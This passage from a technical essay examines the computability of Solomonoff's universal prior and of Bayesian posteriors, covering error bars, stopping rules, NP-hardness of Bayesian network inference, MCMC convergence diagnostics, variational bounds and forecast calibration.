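| Trimmed mixture, normalised | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

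They also prove that no entry can move to an easier level, but for the two trimmed versions the proof covers only specially built universal machines.

The trimmed mixture is very hard to approximate, though it looks like the natural fix for M's missing probability. Given a list of programs, we can build a new program for each number n that first prints n + 1 ones and a zero. It then runs the nth listed program on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and prints another 0 each time that program halts. The new program prints forever only if the nth program halts on every input. Even a method that may revise its answer any finite number of times cannot determine for every n whether the nth program does so.

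Leike and Hutter then design a universal machine on which the new program has n + 2 bits and every other program has a twin of the same length that prints the same output with ones and zeros swapped. In the trimmed mixture, these pairs contribute equally to the probabilities of "n + 1 ones, then a zero" and "n + 1 zeros, then a one", so any difference between the two probabilities comes from the new program. That difference is 2^(−n−2) if the new program prints forever and zero if it doesn't. With estimates that converge to the trimmed mixture, we could therefore eventually tell which of the listed programs always halt, which is impossible.

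For M itself, the important entry is the probability of the next observation. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that this probability is not lower semicomputable. Suppose a program could produce estimates of M(1|x) that only rise toward the true value. An endless run of ones is computable, so M's probability for another 1 must eventually exceed 1/2. A second program can therefore check runs of ones of every length in parallel until an estimate for one of them passes 1/2. The true probability after that run is also above 1/2, because the estimates never fall. The program prints that run followed by a 0. Adding endless ones to this output would again give a computable sequence, so the program can repeat the search and print another 0. Repeating this forever produces a computable sequence in which, infinitely often, a 0 appears where M gave 1 a probability above 1/2. M does not converge on this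 sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem. Estimates that only fall would lead to the same contradiction, since the search could wait for the probability of a 0 to drop below 1/2.

### Why the estimates carry no error bar

Suppose the programs found so far give a total of 2^(−10) to x followed by a 1, and 2^(−12) to x followed by a 0. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 4/5, or 0.80. Next, a slow 8-bit program prints x followed by a 0, which adds 2^(−8) to the second total and lowers the estimate to 4/21, or 0.19. If a 5-bit program later prints x followed by a 1, the estimate rises to 132/149, or 0.89. If 0.89 is the final value, the computation that found the 8-bit program increased the estimate's error from 0.09 to 0.70.

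Programs of any given length eventually stop adding to the totals. No program can compute an upper bound on when this happens for every length, because those bounds could be used to solve the halting problem.

*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) explains that we can approximate a quantity with a known error if one program produces estimates that rise towards it and another produces estimates that fall towards it. We run both until their estimates are within 0.01 of each other, and either estimate is then within 0.01 of the true value. M has only the rising estimates, and its predictions have neither kind.

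The totals allow a crude error bar, which follows from the definitions. Let m be the sum of the two totals, and let u be the probability that random input bits lead to an undecided run, one where the machine is still running and its output so far is x or a beginning of x. In the worst case, all the undecided runs go on to print x followed by the same bit, so the range of possible values for the normalised probability has width u/(m + u). In the example, m was 5/4096 before the slow program finished. Narrowing the range to 0.1 would have required u to be below about 0.00014, but the slow 8-bit program alone contributed 0.0039 to u.

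More running time lowers u, but not to zero, because some of the undecided programs will never print anything again. If m stayed at 5/4096 and a single 12-bit program ran forever without printing again, the range could never be narrower than 1/6.

A cleverer algorithm can do better on some data, but the proof that M is uncomputable also rules out much looser estimates. Suppose a program always stops and reports a number within e of M(1|x), where e is some fixed margin below 1/2. The adversary from that proof can use these reports to print only bits to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2 + e, which contradicts dominance as before. No program can therefore guarantee a margin smaller than 1/2, which is the margin a program gets by answering 1/2 every time.

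### Stopping rules

Sterkenburg argues that stopping the algorithm by a computable rule that always halts it cannot preserve universality. Such a rule might run the algorithm for 2^n steps after n observations, or stop it once the estimate has moved by less than 0.001 in the last million steps. The algorithm and the rule together form a computable predictor, since they turn any data into a prediction. Putnam's argument then gives a computable sequence on which this predictor never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. M's probability for that bit converges to 1, so the gap between the stopped estimate and M ends up at 1/2 or more.

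Choosing the stopping time with coin flips doesn't help, because the adversary can use the forecaster's average probabilities instead, as long as the rule stops with probability 1.

If the forecaster's decisions to stop do not follow a computable rule, the proof does not apply. Sterkenburg replies that such a forecaster can no longer claim that M is within effective reach, because no program could make those decisions.

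Hutter worked out which types of mixture can dominate which, for 49 combinations. No computable semimeasure dominates every computable measure, so a computable predictor cannot be universal even if its probabilities may sum to less than one. If the predictor need only be limit-computable, it can be a measure that dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but no limit-computable semimeasure dominates every limit-computable measure. Sterkenburg adds that the diagonal argument also works at each higher level, where programs have access to the corresponding oracle.

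### The posterior of a named hypothesis

If a system reports the probability of one particular hypothesis instead of predicting the next observation, it can give one side of an error bar. The bounds below follow from the definitions.

Write the universal prior as a mixture over a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, where the weight of each entry is computable. Choose an entry ν that is a computable measure, and call its weight w. Bayes's rule gives

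posterior of ν after x = w × ν(x) / M(x).

A program can compute the numerator of this fraction to any accuracy, but its estimates of the denominator start too low and only rise. Dividing by an estimate that is too low gives a result that is too high, so w × ν(x) divided by the mass found so far is an upper bound on the posterior, and this bound falls towards the true value. Suppose w × ν(x) is 1/1024 and the program has found a total mass of 2/1024. The posterior is then at most 0.5. If the program later finds a further 4/1024, the bound drops to 1/6. Finding more mass can't raise the bound, so the program can state permanently that the posterior of ν is at most 1/6.

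This depends on the weights being computable. If the weight is 2^(−K(ν)), a shorter program for ν may turn up at any time and raise the numerator, because searches approach K only from above. The bound also applies only to a single entry in the list. The same probability distribution appears many times under different programs, and no program can recognise all of those duplicates to add up their weights.

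A lower bound on the posterior needs an upper bound on M(x). Since the total mass is 1, one can get an upper bound by subtracting from 1 the mass found so far on outputs that conflict with x. This bound falls over time toward M(x) + L, where L is the mass of programs whose output agrees with x but ends before completing it. Further searching does not reduce L, and L can only grow as the data get longer.

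The effect is severe on long, irregular data. Suppose that "fair coin" has a weight of 1/4 and that x consists of 100 typical coin flips, so that w × ν(x) is 2^(−102). If programs that never print anything have a mass of 1/1000, the lower bound can never exceed about 2^(−92). Yet the true posterior may well be substantial, because on sequences that are random for the fair coin, M(x) stays within a constant factor of the coin's own probability, so the posterior stays above a fixed positive value however long the sequence becomes.

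Proofs that particular programs will never print again can reduce L. For instance, a program that returns to an earlier state without reading new input will repeat itself forever. But no method removes all of L for every x. If one did, M would have falling estimates as well as rising ones and would therefore be computable, which it is not. Exact posteriors are ruled out for the same reason. If a program could compute the posterior of "fair coin" to any accuracy after any data, it could divide w × 2^(−n) by that posterior, where n is the length of the data, and obtain M(x). In general, the most a system can establish about a named hypothesis under the universal prior is that it is improbable.

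### One prior, many sets of weights

Even if M were computable, it would not determine how much weight each hypothesis has. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011), Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter prove that the two ways of defining a universal prior, by random programs and by a weighted mixture, give the same class of functions.

*A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) extends this to other sources of random bits. The source can be any computable measure that gives every individual infinite sequence probability zero, such as a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten. With a fair coin, every 10-bit program has a probability of about 0.001. With the biased coin, a program of ten ones has a probability of 0.35, and a program of ten zeros one in ten billion. Yet for every universal prior produced with a fair coin, some other universal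 machine produces the same prior from the biased coin. Sterkenburg also shows that some non-universal machine produces it. His later chapter collects these results in a representation theorem, which adds that the weights in the mixture can always be computable.

Mixtures with very different weights can make the same predictions. M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears in the list of hypotheses that it mixes. Suppose we halve every weight and give the freed half to the entry for M. The new mixture is half of M plus half of M, so its predictions are unchanged. But every hypothesis other than M now has half its former posterior, whatever the data, and the entry for M has a posterior of more than 1/2 that no observation changes.

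The three-hypothesis mixture shows the same thing on a small scale. After 1, 1, 1, "all ones" had a posterior of 16/17. If we add the original mixture to the list as a fourth hypothesis with a weight of 1/2, that posterior falls to 8/17, but the probability of another 1 remains 33/34.

A prior's predictions do not determine whether its hypotheses are probabilistic. According to *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), a mixture over deterministic computable sequences is as rich as one over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, because averages of deterministic sequences cover the probabilistic hypotheses. One description of the prior may thus assign posterior probability to "the data come from a fair coin", while another spreads that probability over many long programs that each fix every outcome in advance. Someone who claims a correct posterior has to specify the hypotheses and their weights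 as well as the prior's predictions.

### Different machines, different predictions

The choice of universal machine also affects predictions. We can build a second machine from an ordinary universal one. If the first input bit is 0, the new machine prints ten zeros and then ones forever. If the first bit is 1, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input. The new machine is also universal, and any string's complexity on it is at most one bit higher than on the original.

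After ten zeros, the new machine's prior gives a high probability to a 1. The special program has a mass of 1/2 and predicts a 1, while the other programs that fit the data have a total mass of M(ten zeros)/2. If the ordinary machine gives ten zeros a probability of 0.1, the new prior gives a 1 a probability of at least about 0.91. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds that are "grue", meaning green if already observed and blue otherwise. Goodman asked why past observations should support "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue". A preference for short programs doesn't answer his question without an independent reason to prefer one machine to another.

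But if the eleventh observation is another 0, the special program is ruled out, and the two machines' normalised priors make identical predictions from then on. This is an extreme case of a general result that defenders of Solomonoff's method often cite when critics complain about the choice of machine. Any two universal priors dominate each other up to a constant factor. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that, with probability 1, the normalised versions come to agree about every future event as the data accumulate. Sterkenburg notes that "with probability 1" is essential, because for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The theorem also does not limit how long the disagreement lasts, since a gruesome machine could wait for a million zeros instead of ten.

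### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that two standard defenses of Solomonoff's method undermine each other. The first is that all the universal priors converge, which defenders say in response to the objection that predictions depend on the choice of machine. The second is that programs can approximate these priors, which they say when critics point out that no program computes any of them.

Any usable approximation is a computable predictor, and every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, the one that Putnam's adversary prints. Two approximations can give probability zero to different events, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem then no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event to which another gives zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two polarising, with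 shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement.

For example, suppose one approximation stops its search early and has found only the hypothesis "fair coin". Another searches a little longer, also finds "all zeros", and gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/2. If the data are zeros forever, the first approximation keeps predicting the next 0 with probability 1/2, while the second's probability for it approaches 1. The second's probability that every observation will be 0 also approaches 1, while the first's stays at zero. The two approximations can come from the same machine and differ only in their time limits, so agreeing on a machine would not remove the problem.

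Defenders of the universal prior therefore have to choose between relying on convergence results for priors that nobody can use and relying on approximations whose predictions may always depend on the choice of machine and approximation method. Neth considers accepting only approximations that agree with one another about what is possible. These approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences before seeing any data, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid.

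One objection is that the forecaster's real prior is M, and the approximations are just tools for working out what M implies, much as people use decimals to calculate with π. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical system can have an uncomputable prior, since everything it represents and does seems to fit a computable one. A second reason for doubt is that the approximations lack error bars. Someone who uses 3.14 for π knows that the error is below 0.002, but a forecaster who reports 0.80 for M cannot in general tell whether the true value is closer to 0.8 or to 0.2.

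A better reply is to settle for a weaker guarantee. If two approximations are both Bayesian mixtures, and both give positive weight to the source that generates the data, then each converges to that source's probabilities and therefore to the other. Their predictions can continue to differ only if at least one of them gives that source no weight. This is useful in practice, since a forecaster can say which hypotheses the approximation includes. But it concedes Neth's main point, because the list of included hypotheses assumes more about the world than that it is computable. Neth accepts that such assumptions are no problem for subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as an expression of personal belief and don't expect it to be free of assumptions. The dilemma is a problem only for the claim that Solomonoff's prior is objective or universal.

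### Is the universal prior a gold standard?

Solomonoff thought his method could serve as a standard for other induction systems even though it is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, require such a standard to be at least limit-computable. They consider anything harder useless as a guide to practical research, since ordinary programs cannot compute it even in the limit. M's predictions are limit-computable, but on at least some machines the trimmed mixture's are not. Solomonoff's view has a parallel in philosophy, where some epistemologists study norms that no real reasoner could meet, because real reasoners can come closer to them or fall further short.

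Sterkenburg doubts that "coming closer" means anything here. He argues that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits on the computation so that the predictor counts as an approximation of the universal prior. One example is the predictor that gives every observation a probability of 1/2. Suppose a machine copies its remaining input to its output if the first input bit is 0, and otherwise waits a trillion steps before running an ordinary universal machine. This machine is still universal, because the delay doesn't change what it eventually outputs. But an approximation that stops before a trillion steps includes only the copying program, which behaves like a fair coin on random input. The predictor therefore counts as an approximation of the universal prior, even though it never learns anything from its observations.

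Defenders can answer that the trick works only if one chooses the machine after seeing the predictor. Once everybody has agreed on a machine, a predictor can approximate that machine's prior well or badly, and most will do badly. This meets the charge that the idea is empty. Sterkenburg responds that the theory provides no grounds for the agreement, since all universal machines are equally good by the standard of eventual convergence. Reasons for preferring one machine have to come from elsewhere, and they will look like reasons for expecting some kinds of pattern more than others. He thinks researchers would do better to examine those expectations directly, and that the instruction to approximate the universal prior otherwise amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

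Sterkenburg also objects that the theory does not identify which approximations are better in the short term. The definition of the anytime algorithm gives a partial answer for a fixed machine. Suppose a forecaster uses the same computing budget for every prediction in a finite sequence. If any missing probability counts as a loss, the total log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the mass that the algorithm finds for the whole sequence within that budget. A larger budget can't reduce that mass, so it can't increase the total loss.

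This is consistent with the earlier example, in which more computation moved the estimate from 0.80 to 0.19. Leaving aside programs that print x and nothing more, the forecaster with the smaller budget loses 9.68 bits on x, and the one with the larger budget loses 7.61 because the slow program also predicted x. If the next observation is a 1, they lose another 0.32 and 2.39 bits respectively, so both totals are 10 bits. If it is a 0, the total is 12 bits for the smaller budget and 7.91 for the larger one.

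A forecaster gets this advantage only by using the larger budget from the start. A forecaster who predicted x with the smaller budget and then switched to the larger one would lose 12.07 bits if a 1 followed, more than with either budget used throughout. A larger budget used throughout never does worse on this measure, but the forecaster still cannot tell how much an even larger one would reduce the loss.

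## If the prior is computable, can the posterior be computed?

A forecaster can avoid the universal prior's uncomputable denominators by choosing a smaller, computable prior. By Putnam's argument, it will still fail to predict some computable sequence, but it may be able to compute its posterior, depending on the kind of data it receives.

With discrete data and a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior can be computed. Suppose a program can compute every weight and every hypothesis, and at least one hypothesis with positive weight gives the data x a positive probability. The program can then estimate the numerator and denominator of Bayes's rule to within any error e. Once its estimate b of the denominator is larger than e, the denominator can't be zero, and the calculated posterior is off by at most 2e/b. For the data 1, 1, 1 in the three-hypothesis mixture, b is about 0.53, so estimates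 accurate to 0.00025 give each posterior to within 0.001.

An infinite list also works if one program computes all the hypotheses and can calculate how much weight it leaves out. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the twentieth hypothesis adds less than one millionth to the denominator. The data must have positive probability. Otherwise the program would refine its estimate of the denominator forever, because no finite accuracy can distinguish zero from a very small positive number.

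*On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) proves a general version of this result for discrete observations. It also gives an alternative method, rejection sampling. This method repeatedly simulates an unknown quantity together with its data, and discards the pair if the simulated data differ from the real data. The pairs it keeps are exact draws from the posterior. The average number of simulations per kept pair is 1 divided by the probability of the data, which is about 10^30 for 100 fair coin flips.

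### Conditioning on an exact measurement

Many statistical models treat a measurement, such as a temperature, as a real number with infinitely many digits. Any exact value then usually has probability zero, so the ratio in Bayes's rule becomes 0/0.

Kolmogorov's 1933 definition avoids this by treating the conditional probability as a function of the observed value. Let X be the observation and B an event. A function f is a conditional probability of B given X if, for every range A of values, adding up f over A, with each part of A weighted by its probability, gives the probability that B happens and X falls in A.

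Suppose a fair coin decides how X is drawn. If it lands heads, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and if it lands tails, X has density 2x, which favours larger values. Bayes's rule, with densities in place of probabilities, gives tails a posterior probability of 2x/(1 + 2x), or 0.615 at x = 0.8. Conditioning on the event that X lies between 0.79 and 0.81, which has positive probability, gives the same figure.

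The function f is not unique, because it still satisfies the definition if we change its value at a single point of probability zero. But if some version of f is continuous, that version's value is uniquely determined at every x that the data can come arbitrarily close to.

A program receives X as a stream of digits and must answer after reading finitely many, so any function it computes is continuous. Some posteriors are not continuous, so no program can compute them. Suppose a coin flip decides whether X is a random entry from a list of all fractions or a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Someone who knew the exact value of X could tell how the coin landed, because a uniformly drawn number is almost never a fraction, but no finite number of digits is enough to tell. Even so, Ackerman and colleagues show that a program can approximate this posterior well on average by guessing "fraction"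 whenever X is extremely close to an early entry on the list.

A continuous posterior can be uncomputable too. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) uses a program that prints increasing fractions a₁, a₂, ... whose limit α no program can compute. Let n be the position of the first 1 in the binary digits of a random number X, and let a second variable Y be uniform between aₙ and 1. Simulating X and Y is easy. As X approaches 0, the posterior for Y approaches the uniform distribution between α and 1, which no program can compute. The posterior is uncomputable only at X = 0, which has probability zero. The main theorem of Ackerman and colleagues concerns a posterior that is uncomputable for typical data.

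### A posterior that solves the halting problem

We number all programs 0, 1, 2, ... and choose a program N at random, where program n has probability 0.8 × 5^(−n). We then generate the binary digits of a number X between 0 and 1, running program N for one step per digit. Each digit is a fair coin flip, except that the first digit after the program halts is 0 with probability 2/3.

This joint distribution is computable, since producing k digits of X only requires running program N for about k steps. If N never halts, the conditional density of X is 1 everywhere. If N halts, the density is 4/3 where the biased digit is 0 and 2/3 where it is 1.

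Suppose program 0 is a simple loop that we know never halts. Dividing the posterior of program 1 by the posterior of program 0 cancels the denominators in Bayes's rule and gives 0.2 if program 1 never halts, and 0.267 or 0.133 if it does. With an accurate enough posterior, we could therefore tell whether program 1 halts, and with greater accuracy we could do the same for every other program. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no program can compute this posterior. Flipping coins to obtain an X wouldn't help, because a program could replace the coin flips by trying all strings of digits in parallel until a majority, by probability, gave the same answer.

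Ackerman and colleagues prove the stronger result that the posterior of any single n is uncomputable, even if the program may ignore a set of X values with a total probability just under 1/6. Their proof uses the denominator alone to determine which programs halt. Multiplying the denominator by 15/4 gives a number whose base-5 digits are 3 for each program that never halts and 2 or 4 for each one that halts.

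The theorem rules out computing the posterior to arbitrary accuracy, but a program can still approximate it. The program can run the first t programs for t steps and assume that those still running never halt. Its estimates converge to the posterior as t grows, but it can't give an error bound that shrinks to zero. It can still give crude bounds. All densities lie between 2/3 and 4/3, so the denominator lies between 0.933 and 1.067, and the posterior of program 0 lies between 0.75 and 0.857 whatever the other programs do.

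The posterior can be uncomputable even without sudden jumps in the density of X. Ackerman and colleagues also construct a smoothed version in which the posterior is infinitely differentiable but still uncomputable.

Conditioning is harder for a program that must handle any joint distribution it receives. If an exact value x has probability zero, we can move one billionth of the total probability onto x and pair it with any outcome we like. This barely changes the joint distribution, but the conditional distribution at x becomes whatever we chose. A finite approximation to the joint distribution therefore determines nothing about the conditional distribution at x. Ackerman and colleagues prove that for any such program, any computable joint distribution and any computable x, there is a description of that distribution from which the program derives no informative fact about the conditional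 distribution at x.

### Noise makes the posterior computable

In the halting construction, a program can simulate data under each hypothesis but cannot evaluate the density of the data it observes. Measurement error can make this density computable.

Suppose the instrument reports X = U + E, where U is the true quantity and E is an error. Let V be anything else we want to learn about. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the posterior of U and V given X is computable if three conditions hold: a program can simulate U, V and E, the error is independent of U and V, and E has a bounded density p that a program can compute. Given U = u, the density of X at x is p(x − u), so

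probability of B given x = (average of p(x − U), counting 0 when B fails) / (average of p(x − U)).

A program can compute both averages to any accuracy. The bound on p matters because it limits how much rare, unexamined values of U can contribute.

For example, suppose the temperature is either 20 or 21 degrees, with equal probability, and the thermometer's error follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A reading of 21.5 is e (about 2.718) times as likely at 21 degrees as at 20. The posterior probability of 21 degrees is therefore 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73.

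This covers much of practical statistics, because scientists commonly model a measurement as a true value plus random error, and a regression with normal errors has the same form. The theorem also extends to other models with a bounded, computable density for the data given the unknowns. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) builds this condition into a small programming language for statistical models. A short program in the language can express the halting construction, but the language's library allows conditioning on continuous data only when such a density is available.

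Rounding also avoids the problem. An instrument that displays 20.3 shows only that the value lies between 20.25 and 20.35. That interval usually has positive probability, so the ordinary ratio formula for conditional probability applies.

Neither remedy recovers the posterior for the exact value. If we add normal noise to the halting construction and shrink it towards zero, the noisy posterior converges to the exact one. But no program can determine in general how small the noise must be for a requested accuracy, because such a program would make the exact posterior computable. The noise therefore has to be part of the model and can't be used as a numerical method for getting around the theorem.

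### Computable but expensive

For finitely many variables with finitely many values, a program can always compute the posterior by adding up entries in a table, but the table may be enormous. Fifty binary variables have 2^50 joint states, about 1.13 × 10^15, and at a billion additions per second, one pass through the table takes 13 days. With 60 variables, it takes about 36 years.

Bayesian networks store such distributions compactly. Each variable has a few "parents", and the network lists that variable's probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. If each of 50 binary variables has at most three parents, 400 numbers are enough. But computer scientists showed in the 1990s that a compact description does not guarantee fast inference.

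In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990), Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in general networks is NP-hard, even when the task is only to decide whether a chosen variable has a positive probability of taking a given value. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of search and scheduling problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

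The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each letter in the formula becomes a fair coin flip, and further variables evaluate the formula piece by piece. With n letters, the last variable is true with probability s/2^n, where s is the number of true/false assignments that satisfy the formula. For "(A or B) and (not A or C)", four of the eight assignments satisfy it, so the probability is 1/2. The probability is above zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and deciding whether it can is a standard NP-hard problem. Calculating the probability exactly amounts to counting the solutions, and Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every counting problem of this kind.

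Probabilities in a Bayesian network are easy to approximate if there are no observations. About 18,500 simulated cases are enough to estimate any variable's probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many variables the network has. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993) that approximating a probability conditional on observations to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard.

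Their result also follows from the formula network. We condition on the formula being true and estimate the probability that the first letter is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the actual probability isn't zero, so some solution makes that letter true. If the estimate is below 1/2, some solution makes it false. We fix the letter to that value and repeat with the next one. After n estimates this produces a solution if one exists, and we can check it by substituting it into the formula.

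These are worst-case results, and many networks are much easier. Tree-shaped ones allow fast exact inference. But inference can also be hard in typical cases. Ackerman and colleagues mention one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hard to reverse even on typical inputs. Choosing a random string and applying such a function takes little time, but sampling from the posterior of the string given the output is infeasible.

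### What sampling can certify

Because exact calculation takes a lot of computation, statisticians often use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the possible values of the unknowns. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. To decide whether it has run long enough, users typically run several walks, called chains, and check that a statistic called R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, is close to 1. They also check the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

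Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, tested these checks on a target with two well-separated humps of equal probability. Four chains started in the same hump and stayed there for 20,000 steps each, missing half the distribution. Over 30 repetitions, R̂ never exceeded 1.0023, against a usual limit of 1.01, and the effective sample size never fell below 4,858, against a usual minimum of 200.

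Adding more checks of this kind can't establish that a chain has converged. Each check compares the average of some function under the chain with its average under the target, and finitely many averages don't determine a distribution. For example, a fair choice between −1 and 1 has the same mean and variance as the standard normal distribution. Matsui Smola proves that for any finite checklist, some chain with the right long-run behaviour passes every check exactly at every finite time without having converged. The theorem comes from a recent preprint, *MCMC Can See Can't See*, and doesn't imply that chains in everyday use behave this way. The paper also derives an upper bound on the remaining error, but only if the user assumes a limit on how that error can be distributed, for instance by bounding how far the starting distribution is from the target.

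Pairs of chains can provide more direct evidence. Corenflos and Dau (2025), in *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, describe a method that Biswas and colleagues published in 2019. It runs two copies of a chain, one L steps behind the other, and links their random choices so that they eventually meet. If τ is the step at which they meet, then

error after t steps ≤ expected value of max(0, (τ − L − t)/L, rounded up).

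The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the chain's and the target's probabilities for any event. Suppose L is 100 and we want to bound the error after 500 steps. If 990 of 1,000 pairs meet by step 600 and the other ten meet at step 750, each of those ten counts as 2, so the estimated bound is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

The inequality is a theorem, but the 0.02 is an estimate from 1,000 pairs. In the two-hump example, pairs that start in the same hump would usually meet quickly, which would make the error look tiny. The true error is about 1/2, so the expected value must be at least that large, and very rare, very late meetings must account for most of it. A modest number of runs will probably include none of them.

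Corenflos and Dau extend the approach to other measures of error. They give each chain a weight, initially proportional to the target's density at its starting point divided by the starting distribution's density there. When two linked chains meet, they share their weights, and the unevenness of the weights gives an estimated upper bound on the error. As the number of chains grows, the chance that this estimate falls short of the true error by more than any fixed amount tends to zero. This guarantee is asymptotic, with no stated confidence level for a finite run. They describe their bounds as conservative.

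### Variational methods and narrower guarantees

Variational methods replace random sampling with optimisation. They choose the member of a simple family of distributions closest to the posterior, usually as measured by relative entropy. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) shows that relative entropy can be very small while the estimated mean and variance are arbitrarily wrong. Suppose the posterior puts 99 per cent of its probability in a narrow peak at 0 and 1 per cent in a narrow peak at 10,000, and the approximation includes only the peak at 0. The relative entropy of the approximation from the posterior is about 0.01 nats, but the posterior mean is 100 and the approximation's mean is 0.

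The same work derives computable bounds on the errors in the mean and variance if the tails of the distributions satisfy certain conditions. Optimisation itself provides weaker guarantees. According to *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (2026), a program with valid bounds on its numerical errors can prove that one approximation scores better than another. But convergence to a local optimum, even with finitely many further checks, doesn't prove that the approximation is close to the best available.

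An error bound can also be correct but useless to a forecaster who cannot compute it. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) proves that the total error stays bounded when a system repeatedly updates an approximate posterior, but states that its bounds are "generally not computable in practice".

Restricting the model can make the bounds computable. *Data-informed posterior approximation for Bayesian linear inverse problems* (2026) derives bounds for models that reconstruct an unknown signal from linear measurements, and a program can update these bounds with negligible extra computation as it refines the approximation. Zaiser (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, gives upper and lower bounds on the posterior for a class of programs that make random choices and may loop indefinitely.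 Running the loops for longer raises the lower bounds, much as running more programs raises the estimates of M. The method obtains upper bounds, which M lacks, by finding a property that limits how much probability the remaining iterations can contribute. When it finds one, the two bounds converge to the exact posterior as it runs more iterations.

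## Can a system guarantee that its probabilities are calibrated?

A system can compute its posterior exactly and still output probabilities that don't match how often events occur. For example, the three-hypothesis mixture ended up assigning 1 a probability of 0.5 on the coin that comes up 1 nine times in ten.

To measure the mismatch over T forecasts, take each value p that the forecaster announced. Let n(p) be the number of times it announced p, and m(p) the number of those occasions on which a 1 followed. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, use the standard definition:

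calibration error = the sum of |m(p) − p × n(p)| over all announced values p.

Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 on 60 days, of which 21 are rainy, and 0.8 on 40 days, of which 30 are rainy. The expected numbers of rainy days are 18 and 32, so the error is |21 − 18| + |30 − 32| = 5, or 0.05 per day. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if the error per forecast tends to zero. The mixture's error per forecast on the biased coin tends to 0.4.

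### Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative

A forecaster who always says 0.5 on the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is calibrated but never picks up the pattern. *Calibeating*, a paper on improving other people's forecasts, separates calibration from the ability to pick up patterns by sorting days into bins by forecast value. The refinement score is the average squared distance between each outcome and the average outcome in its bin. Forecasts that match the sequence exactly score 0, and the constant forecast scores 1/4.

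The average squared error of the forecasts is the refinement score plus a penalty for miscalibration, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the average outcome in its bin. A forecaster who says 0.4 before every 0 and 0.6 before every 1 is badly calibrated, with a penalty of 0.16. But the refinement score is 0, so the average squared error is only 0.16, lower than the perfectly calibrated constant forecast's 0.25.

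### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) is about coherent forecasters, whose forecasts all come from a single prior by the rules of probability. A rule can pick days using only what the forecaster knows before the outcome, such as "days with a forecast between 0.29 and 0.31". Dawid proved that, for any such rule, the forecaster must give probability one to the claim that, if the rule picks infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast on those days and the proportion on which the event occurs tends to zero.

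The proof uses the discrepancy between each outcome (1 or 0) and its forecast, calculated as the outcome minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each discrepancy has an expected value of zero given the past, so the discrepancies behave like winnings in a fair game. The proof divides the discrepancy on the kth chosen day by k and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/4 = π²/24, or about 0.41. The total winnings in a fair game with bounded variance converge to a finite value with probability one, and a standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the discrepancies tends to zero.

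The same calculation gives a result for finite records. Over 10,000 forecasts, the forecaster must assign a probability of at least 99 per cent that the average discrepancy is within 0.05 of zero.

This certainty is not evidence of calibration, because it comes from the prior being tested, and every prior produces it. Before the first flip, the three-hypothesis mixture also assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, but it is not calibrated on the biased coin. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is coherent but is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of no rain on every even-numbered day.

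A coherent forecaster cannot adjust its forecasts to correct for a bad record. Suppose a forecaster names the median of tomorrow's maximum temperature each day, and the temperature turns out higher on 80 per cent of days. By the definition of a median, the forecaster gave a higher temperature a probability of 1/2 each day, whatever had happened before. The prior therefore treats these outcomes as independent fair coin flips. Under that prior, the record gives no reason to change the next median, so a forecaster who changes it because of the record has abandoned the prior.

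Dawid found this troubling, since miscalibration is clearly possible and a sensible person should not assign zero probability to something that could happen. He proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program and replace them if the record is bad, although this breaks the rules of coherence. Kadane answered that no finite record contradicts a claim about an infinite limit, and that the prior already specifies a response to every possible record. The finite version of the theorem weakens his first point. If the average discrepancy over 10,000 days is 0.3, then either an event with a prior probability below 1 per cent has occurred, or the prior was poor.

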